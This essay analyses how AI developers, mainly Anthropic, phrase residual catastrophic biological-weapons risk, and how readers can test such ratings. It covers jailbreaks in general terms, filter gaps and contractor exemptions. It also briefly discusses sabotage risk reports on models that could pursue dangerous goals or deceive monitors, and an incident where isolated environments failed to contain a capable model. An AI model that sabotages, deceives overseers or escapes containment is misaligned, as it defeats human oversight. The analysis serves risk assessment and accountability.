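# "Very low but not negligible": how AI developers describe remaining catastrophic biological risk, and how to check what they say

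## The statement and what a reader needs to know first

Large language models now beat specialists on some virology tests, and the companies that build them worry that someone will use that knowledge to make a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations, and vetting users who need looser restrictions. The risk that remains despite these safeguards is called residual risk, and some developers now publicly state how large they think it is.

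Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers every model the company runs, including those it keeps for internal use. A table in the report gives one rating for each of four ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe.

| Danger | What could happen | Rating, February 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; limited ability to deceive; monitoring |
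| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or gets out of control | "Very low" | The models are far from able to do the work alone |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain such weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Safeguards on the stronger models; weaker abilities in the rest |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams build something far more damaging than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The best model cannot yet help enough |

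It looks odd that Anthropic gave a worse rating to the weapons Claude supposedly could not help anyone build than to known weapons. It called the danger from the first group "inherently uncertain", and the only safeguard it listed was continued monitoring of what the models could do. For known weapons, it had several safeguards in place, and the reliability of that rating depends on how well they work.

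The table contains four short phrases and no probabilities, although Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The words also overlap, because "low" is both one of the ratings in the table and Anthropic's summary of all four risks just below it.

### Where the phrase came from

The wording was first used for a different risk, one that didn't involve a human attacker. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded in October 2025 that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It mainly assessed whether Claude Opus 4, the company's strongest model when the writing began, had consistent dangerous goals and whether it could carry out complex sabotage without anyone noticing.

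Bowman and colleagues also explained why they called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case", the usual term for a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case implies that the developer has met a level of risk fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing the level they believed existed. The later "very low" ratings are also estimates, and Anthropic had not first written down how low the risk needed to be.

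On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the phrase to "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later the company used the same words in the Risk Report to describe the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had developed the phrase for models misbehaving on their own, and now also applied it to people misusing them. The evidence about misuse is different: how much a novice gains from the model, how often the filters fail, and how many people would try. The shared wording is therefore no reason to think the two probabilities are close.

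The outside scrutiny did not carry over either. For the 2025 pilot, an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both saw unpublished evidence and endorsed the conclusion, though with doubts about parts of the argument. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy that introduced Risk Reports, it said that its current models did not yet require external review, though it was already running pilots.

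The phrase appeared again in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic described the model as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6 and able to save even experts substantial time on relevant tasks. It still rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", explaining that its safeguards, including improved filters, were sufficient to keep the risk at that level. Because the model was much more capable, the unchanged rating depends mostly on those safeguards. Anthropic did change its wording for sabotage risk, which it described as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

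Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from known weapons as "low". After disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters, the company applied that rating to February as well, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August report appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, still covers the August edition, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027 on Anthropic's schedule of one every three to six months.

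### The terms

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what the AI contributes. In February, Anthropic's threat model for known weapons focused on individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to commit mass murder, and who could go from novice to something like expert with a capable model's help. The company prioritized biological agents that could start a pandemic. It judged that a chemical catastrophe would probably take many attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

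"Catastrophic" has two meanings in Anthropic's documents. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the Risk Reports, it means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, the company uses a much broader definition, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An attack that killed a hundred people would clearly count under the compliance definition but perhaps not under the policy's.

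Anthropic sorts models by two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, meant in the April system card that a model could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version counts only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model might help attackers. CB-2 judgements from April and August therefore rest on different definitions.

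Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. It matters more than how much the model knows, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find in a minute gives almost no uplift, however high it scores on a biology exam.

The main safeguard is the blocking classifier, a separate model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and stops harmful answers. Some legitimate researchers can't work with it switched on, so Anthropic grants exemptions to users it has vetted. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that it gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a range of harmful questions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone attempting a weapon would need help with many different steps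 over months, and a technique that unlocks one answer would help with little of that.

Anthropic publishes its ratings in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each major model release and reports the tests on that model. A Risk Report covers all the company's models together with their safeguards, and gives an overall level of risk, both marginal (what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models) and absolute (the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's). When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The Mythos Preview card contains such a discussion but refers to the February report for its reasons, so the April rating was no better supported than the argument in that report.

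### From "the model cannot help" to "the safeguards hold"

In the first version of its scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time. The central promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, was still to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

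Under a scheme like that, the simplest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it is too weak to help a novice make a weapon. It then hardly matters whether its filters let some harmful content through.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rely on that argument for Claude Opus 4. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, explains that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with basic science training who tried to develop such weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

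One test behind that decision shows how close it was. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70%, which is within the margin of error, so the trial left it unclear whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Every plan still contained critical failures. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, which is well below 70% even at the top of the range, and Anthropic left that model under ASL-2.

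More testing hasn't cleared this up. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that their limited abilities kept the risk low, but passing those tests didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies with real participants might settle more, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in. Anthropic also gave more basic reasons for its uncertainty: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much a novice would be held back by lacking unwritten, hands-on knowledge. In September 2025 it had conceded that its own staff debated how large the risk was and even whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

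The ratings take their present form mainly because Anthropic could no longer say with confidence whether a model was below the threshold. Once a yes or no was not enough, the company had to describe abilities, attackers and safeguards together and state the overall risk. It regards its May 2025 report on its safeguards as a "proto-Risk Report", and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy to require regular Risk Reports. California, New York and the European Union have also started to require the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

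Anthropic has since come to rely more on safeguards. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It placed the model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had launched another model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Because Anthropic advertises its models' usefulness to scientists, I'd take this blocking as better evidence of how seriously it rates the models' raw ability than any adjective in a table.

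A rating that depends on safeguards is also more fragile than one that depends on the model being too weak to help. A weak model will stay too weak at least until someone finds a better way to use it, but a safeguard can fail suddenly if a universal jailbreak becomes public or someone forgets to switch it on for one group of users.

### The order in which to check a rating

1. Fix the claim. Which attackers, which weapons, which models, over what period, and whose definition of "catastrophic"? A rating for a model that a few partners can use is a different claim from a rating for one that anybody can.
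2. Write out the argument in steps, and mark those the conclusion can't survive without. For known weapons these will mostly be claims about safeguards.
3. Look at how much the model helps with its safeguards off, whom it helps, and compared with what.
4. Ask whether the safeguards ran on all use, including contractors, staff and exempted customers, and how they held up against people who were trying hard to break them. The February rating came apart at this step.
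5. Put a number on the remaining risk, even a rough one with a wide range. "Very low" can mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another.
6. Ask how much the absence of known attacks really supports. A quiet year is what one would expect if the risk were tiny, and also if it were several times larger.
7. Find out who outside the company has checked the rating, and what they were allowed to see.
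8. Leave acceptability until last. In February Anthropic argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", in part because staying in business lets it do other useful things. A reader can accept every rating in the table and still reject that.

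## Turning the phrase into a claim that can be tested

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic called the "contribution to catastrophic risk in this category from our AI models" very low but not negligible. Suppose that a year later a small group released a known pathogen, forty people died, and investigators found months of Claude conversations on a member's laptop. It would be hard to tell whether the rating had been wrong, because forty deaths may not count as a catastrophe, the group might have succeeded without Claude, and very unlikely events sometimes happen.

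Even if a developer states a small probability precisely, one attack or one year without an attack can't show whether it was right. But people can check the assumptions behind it, such as whether the filters ran for everyone the rating covers, or whether novices get as little help as the developer thinks. They can only do this if the rating is specific enough to check those assumptions against.

### What a rating must specify

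- The event: who attacks, with what kind of weapon, and how much the model has to have helped.
- The severity: how many deaths, or how much damage, make the event count.
- The period: a year, a decade, or the months until the next report.
- The models and users: whether internal models, contractors, exempted customers and thieves are in or out.
- The baseline: what the attacker would have used otherwise.
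- The confidence: how sure the developer is, and which assumption it trusts least.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the chance of an event or the expected damage, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the harm. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when deciding which threats to prioritise. The difference matters a lot for pandemics. The February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of another such loss sounds very low, but the expected cost is $1.6 billion. In the same chapter, Anthropic calls the expected harm from biological attacks "substantial" even if few people attempt one. The rating most naturally describes a chance, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

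### The February statement, item by item

| Item | What Anthropic fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Individuals or small groups with modest resources use a known chemical or biological weapon | How much a model must have helped for the attack to count |
| Severity | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Any number of deaths or amount of damage |
| Period | The present ("currently") | How far ahead the rating looks |
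| Models and users | All of Anthropic's models, including internal ones | Whether the evidence covered every group of users |
| Baseline | Other developers' models; separately, an industry in which every developer resembles Anthropic | What other developers' models can do, and how many developers to count |
| Confidence | Nothing in the rating itself | How far the doubts elsewhere in the chapter weaken it |

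The event is the best specified of the six. Anthropic names the attackers, the weapons and the route. It acknowledges that how much of an attack to attribute to the AI would depend on how much the AI sped up the attackers and what they would have done without it, but it doesn't set a threshold. If a group needed one year with Claude and would have needed three without it, a reader can't tell whether the rating covers the attack.

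The missing period is a bigger problem. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade, so the same risk can be stated as two very different numbers. It's also unclear whether a rating should cover the attacks that happen in a given period or the help that a developer's models give in that period. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, so someone who got help in February might not attack until the autumn, by which time a newer report would have replaced the rating. Rating the help seems better, because the safeguards act on the help, and outsiders can examine how they worked during those months without waiting years for an attack. According to thezvi, Anthropic did give a period for one risk in the August report, where it estimated the danger from novel weapons per decade. It's odd that the February rating for known weapons,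 which Anthropic thinks are much easier to make, has no period.

The February report gives more detail about users than its summary suggests. Anthropic lists a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the blocking classifiers, a few hundred other exempted users, and a government product for people with US security clearances, with no fixed limit on their number. The list omits the contractors who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 of them exchanged roughly 133 million messages with models whose classifiers were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk rating applied to "our AI models" without exception, so it covered these contractors even though the evidence behind it did not. Developers should therefore list the groups of users each rating covers and identify the groups whose safeguards someone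 has checked.

Anthropic uses several baselines. Its description of the threat compares a model with the public internet, and its marginal rating compares Anthropic's models with those of other developers. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a footnote on novel weapons suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The advantage of a fixed baseline like this is that it doesn't change when competitors release new models. If the comparison is with other companies' current models, Anthropic's rating improves each time a competitor releases a more dangerous one, even if Claude hasn't changed.

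In February, Anthropic attached "substantial uncertainty" to its rating for novel weapons but not to its rating for known weapons. Yet in the chapter on known weapons, it reports "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Claude Opus 4 and its successors pose, and "high uncertainty" about whether its stronger models meet the CB-1 threshold. It also says it would be less confident in its safeguards if a single session could give an attacker real help. Most readers will see the table at the front but not these passages.

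Outside reviewers have run into the same vagueness. Before assessing the "very low" rating for automated research, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) restates it as a claim about catastrophic risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". This specifies which models the claim covers, but not a time period or a threshold for severity.

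### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose ten developers each run models that add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and that these chances are independent. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution very low. The chance of at least one such attack in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Over a decade it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which few people would call very low for an event on the scale of a pandemic.

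The developers' contributions add up in that example, but they may instead overlap. If an attacker could do equally well with any of the ten models, withdrawing one would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would use another. Every developer's marginal risk would then be zero, and all ten could truthfully publish a marginal rating of "negligible" in a year when the industry as a whole posed a 1% risk.

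A related problem is that an attacker needs only one company's safeguards to fail, so the industry can be exposed most of the time even if each company's safeguards usually work. In an earlier analysis that the February report quotes, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. This figure is cautious, since by February Anthropic knew of no such case in more than six months. If each of ten developers had a gap on one day in ten, and the gaps were independent, at least one company's models would be vulnerable to such a jailbreak on about 65% of days (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true figure would be lower if the gaps coincided, which is plausible because one technique often works on several companies' models. An attacker who needs weeks of help would also have to keep switching between models.

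Anthropic gives a similar reason for rewriting its policy. It argues that the total risk depends on many developers, and that if one careful company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore reports both marginal and absolute risk, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk even if they add little to the total. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that the marginal risk is low, the policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors.

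In February, Anthropic said that "very low but not negligible" described both the absolute and the marginal risk from known weapons. That is possible only if the phrase covers a wide enough range. The marginal risk is ordinarily the smaller of the two, because it leaves out everything attackers could have done with another company's model. So if the absolute risk is low enough to count as "very low", the marginal risk is too, but it might be too small to count as "not negligible". In the example where ten contributions add up, the absolute risk is ten times the marginal risk, so the phrase has to cover at least a tenfold range. Where the models are interchangeable, the marginal risk is zero and the phrase can't describe both.

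Anthropic never said how wide its categories are, so the claim could be true. But a phrase that covers a tenfold range can't show whether the risk has doubled or tripled. The claim about absolute risk is the one that matters, because if it holds, the upper limit on marginal risk follows. Anthropic supported that claim with a single sentence beginning "We believe". To make the case properly, it needed to say how many developers it had in mind and how likely their safeguards were to fail at different times.

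The meaning of "absolute" risk has also shifted. In February, it meant the risk across an industry in which every developer resembled Anthropic. One passage of the July policy defines it as the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which sounds like the risk from Anthropic's models alone, but elsewhere the policy uses the industry-wide sense. The two can differ by a factor of roughly the number of developers, so anyone comparing ratings from different months needs to know which one Anthropic meant.

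### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Anthropic's scaling policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms but gives no general number for how severe they must be. For novel weapons, the July policy adds a benchmark of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. For known weapons, the threshold is still "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which depends on the definition of "catastrophic".

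SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute's text, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, with a material contribution from a developer's model, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

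Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an attack that killed nobody could qualify. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary. Legislators had set it at 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Which dangers matter depends on which definition is used. For example, Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones, but under California's SB 53, one chemical release that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold if a model had given expert-level help. Small attacks are also easier to carry out than pandemics, so the probability of crossing California's threshold must be higher than that of crossing Anthropic's, perhaps many times higher. Readers therefore cannot infer the level of risk under SB 53 from a "very low" rating under Anthropic's policy.

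The statute is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can subtract what a textbook or a website would have told the attacker, but not what a competitor's chatbot would have. That makes the statutory risk much closer to the risk from one company's models alone than to marginal risk. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. It isn't obvious how a court would apply that to a rating whose author uses the same word in a different sense.

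### Scales that define their words

Several other fields have defined the words they use for small chances. The closest match to Anthropic's phrase comes from veterinary medicine. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and Defra, the British environment and farming ministry, have used a scale on which "negligible" means so rare that it doesn't merit consideration and "very low" means very rare but impossible to exclude.

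Three other well-known scales use percentages. One is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets the standard for analysis in the American intelligence agencies. British intelligence analysts use another, called the "probability yardstick". The third is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale, taken here from the panel's 2010 guidance to authors. The table gives the lowest steps of each.

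| Scale | Lowest step | Next step | Step after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal health (EFSA, WOAH, Defra) | Negligible: too rare to merit consideration | Very low: very rare but cannot be excluded | Low: rare but does occur |
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| UK probability yardstick | Remote chance: up to 5% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
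| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Unlikely: 0–33% |

On the animal-health scale, "very low but not negligible" is redundant, because "very low" is already above "negligible". Moving up one step to "low", as Anthropic did for known weapons in August, would mean that such events do occur. That meaning suits the spread of animal diseases, where officials have long records of shipments and outbreaks. It is a poor fit for catastrophic attacks using known weapons because, as Anthropic notes, terrorist attacks with such weapons have so far been rare and caused limited casualties. Using the animal-health terms would clarify the order of the categories but not the probabilities behind them.

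The percentage scales do have numbers, but their steps are too coarse at the bottom. thezvi quotes Anthropic's August report as putting the expected damage from a 1% annual chance of a COVID-sized event at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. On the IPCC's scale, that chance still falls within "exceptionally unlikely", as does a chance a thousand times smaller. A scale for catastrophes would need steps of perhaps a factor of ten, going down to at least one in a million.

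A developer who doesn't use one of these scales can also badly mislead readers who know it. In August, Anthropic described the whole chain of events leading to an attack with a novel weapon as "highly unlikely", while treating 1 in 50 per decade as a high-end estimate and citing others as low as 1 in 20,000. British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" to mean 10–20%, which is at least five times Anthropic's high-end figure and thousands of times the lowest estimate.

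ICD 203 also bars analysts from putting a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might think an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are poor. The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence that includes "very low", so a climate scientist might read "very low" as a comment on the evidence. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", combines likelihood and confidence, which makes it hard to tell whether the risk could be higher than "low".

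An undefined scale also makes changes hard to interpret. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". That could mean the risk had grown by a fifth or by a factor of twenty.

### How people read such words

In 1951, CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and found that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely, with answers ranging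 from 80 to 20 against to 80 to 20 in favour.

This anecdote involved only a handful of colleagues, but later experiments found the same kind of confusion. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and put numbers on words such as "very unlikely". Many answers fell outside the IPCC's official ranges, even among volunteers who could look the ranges up. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. People again placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read small chances as larger than they were meant to be. Their answers matched the IPCC's meaning better when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

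Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Some participants saw only the words, while others could also see the numbers in a table they could click on, in a pop-up when they moved the mouse over the word, or in brackets in the sentence itself. Putting the numbers in brackets raised the share of interpretations that matched the official meaning from 32% to 66%. The table and the pop-up made little difference, so a glossary at the back of a risk report probably wouldn't help much.

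Harris and Corner (2011) found that people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome. Readers may take "very low" to mean a higher probability for a pandemic than for a software fault. Anthropic used the phrase for several quite different dangers in one table.

None of these experiments tested "very low but not negligible", and nearly all of the ranges they tested are above 1%, so they can't show how badly readers would misjudge the risk when the true figure is one in many thousands. People have very little experience of chances that small, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

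A version of the February rating that people could check would put numbers in the sentence itself. The one below covers the marginal sense only, and the absolute sense would need a sentence of its own. The dates, death toll, probability and level of confidence are invented for illustration, because Anthropic gave none:

> There is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that help from an Anthropic model, obtained between 1 March and 31 August 2026, will enable individuals or small groups with modest resources to kill more than 100,000 people with a known chemical or biological weapon by the end of 2031. The estimate covers help that anyone obtains, whether through a public product, an exemption, a contractor's account or stolen weights. It counts only attacks that the attackers could not have carried out with the internet and other developers' models. Anthropic has moderate confidence in this figure,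 and least confidence in the assumption that attackers need help over many weeks.

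## How other developers describe the risk that remains

Anthropic describes the remaining biological risk with a level, such as "low". OpenAI announces that it has judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. Other developers have set a pass mark on a test, or have described a precaution without saying how much risk is left. No single scale covers all of these statements, and different evidence would disprove each one.

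### OpenAI's test of sufficiency

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) first sorts models by what they could do without safeguards. In biology, a model counts as High if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It counts as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. These thresholds roughly match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

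OpenAI does not release a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". It applies the same test to a Critical model during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient also have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

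OpenAI is more precise than Anthropic about severity. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. But OpenAI doesn't specify in its framework how improbable such harm must be for the risk to count as "sufficiently minimized." The phrase leaves unclear whether OpenAI has made the risk as small as it can or only small enough to release the model.

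OpenAI's standard can also change. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. This is an argument from marginal risk, and it could let OpenAI call its safeguards "sufficient" because a competitor's were worse. OpenAI is also replacing the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), so its later judgments may use a different test.

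OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It covers "systemic" risks, a term OpenAI uses for both catastrophic risks under California's SB 53 and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. California's threshold is far below the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses two standards of severity.

### What OpenAI said about its GPT-6 models

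OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* is the system card for a model that can browse the web and run programs. It explains that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology in July 2025, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI again treated the model as High as a precaution and concluded that it was not Critical. It reported that its leadership had determined that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report behind that judgment, partly to avoid helping attackers.

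That verdict covers biological, chemical and cyber risks together. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and most of the new safeguards were for that. The public can't tell whether Astra passed easily or narrowly on biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly says that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but this follows a passage about cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model, so it doesn't clearly amount to a finding about biology.

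The Astra card does explain why OpenAI thinks its biological safeguards work. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer. It relies on refusals, blocked answers and banned accounts to create "meaningful friction". It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and tries to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Friction delays attackers and makes some give up but doesn't stop them all, so OpenAI is claiming less than "sufficient" suggests.

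OpenAI published more numbers about its safeguards than about the risk. Astra refused 98.2% of a set of adversarial prompts about the most severe biological topics, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to get past earlier models. OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that protect the public product, so Sol's users could get harmful answers far less than 90% of the time. Still, OpenAI released both models under the same framework, and a reader who saw only that both had passed could not tell that one layer of protection had improved so much.

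The latest card is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). This rating describes what the models can do before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after them. The same model could receive both ratings, so comparing them doesn't show which company's product is more dangerous.

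### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to write down more of its reasoning, though so far mainly about a danger other than biological risk. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves.

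OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extended the approach from training to release, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. This followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

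Good evidence that a model can't escape its test environment doesn't show how much a novice could learn from it. A safety case for biological misuse would need to show how much the model helps, how often the filters fail and which users they miss. It would also have to state how much risk is acceptable, which the sufficiency verdict on Astra does not do.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot

Google's approach is close to OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. When Google updated the framework in September 2025, it said it would review any model that had reached one of these levels before releasing it, to show how it had reduced the risks to "manageable levels". This is also a judgement of sufficiency, because "manageable" describes what Google thinks it can cope with and gives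 no probability.

In October 2026, Google introduced its safety work on a new model in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has separate chapters, each with its own conclusion, on whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and on how well the safeguards cover such requests and resist attack. Anyone quoting the report on residual risk needs the conclusion about safeguards, because the one about the model's abilities describes the danger without them.

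Google also devotes a section to the "key assumptions" behind its assessment of losing control of a model. The weapons chapter has no section with that heading, but one would be useful because the case for biological safeguards also depends on assumptions, such as how many answers an attacker needs.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model whose risk was "critical", withhold one whose risk was "high", and release one whose risk was "moderate". Meta defined a moderate-risk model as one that would not significantly help anyone carry out the framework's catastrophic scenarios, which included attacks with biological weapons. "Moderate" was the lowest level on Meta's scale, although it sounds worse than Anthropic's "low".

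xAI, the company behind the Grok models, chose a number. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before release. Restricted queries included requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Meta and xAI wrote these rules for the models of 2025, so anyone judging a newer model should look up the edition in force when it came out.

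Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), has described removing hazardous material from its training data. This matters more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and account bans. Removing hazardous training data is one of the few protections that can last after a download. But it protects only against the dangers the removed material covered. A model trained without hacking material may know just as much biology as one trained with it. Even a developer that removes biological material still has to report what the model can do to show how much risk remains.

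| Developer | Document | Date | Wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | Safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch" | Judgement that safeguards suffice |
| Google | Update to the Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Risks reduced to "manageable levels" | Judgement that safeguards suffice |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Release if the risk is "moderate" | Level of risk |
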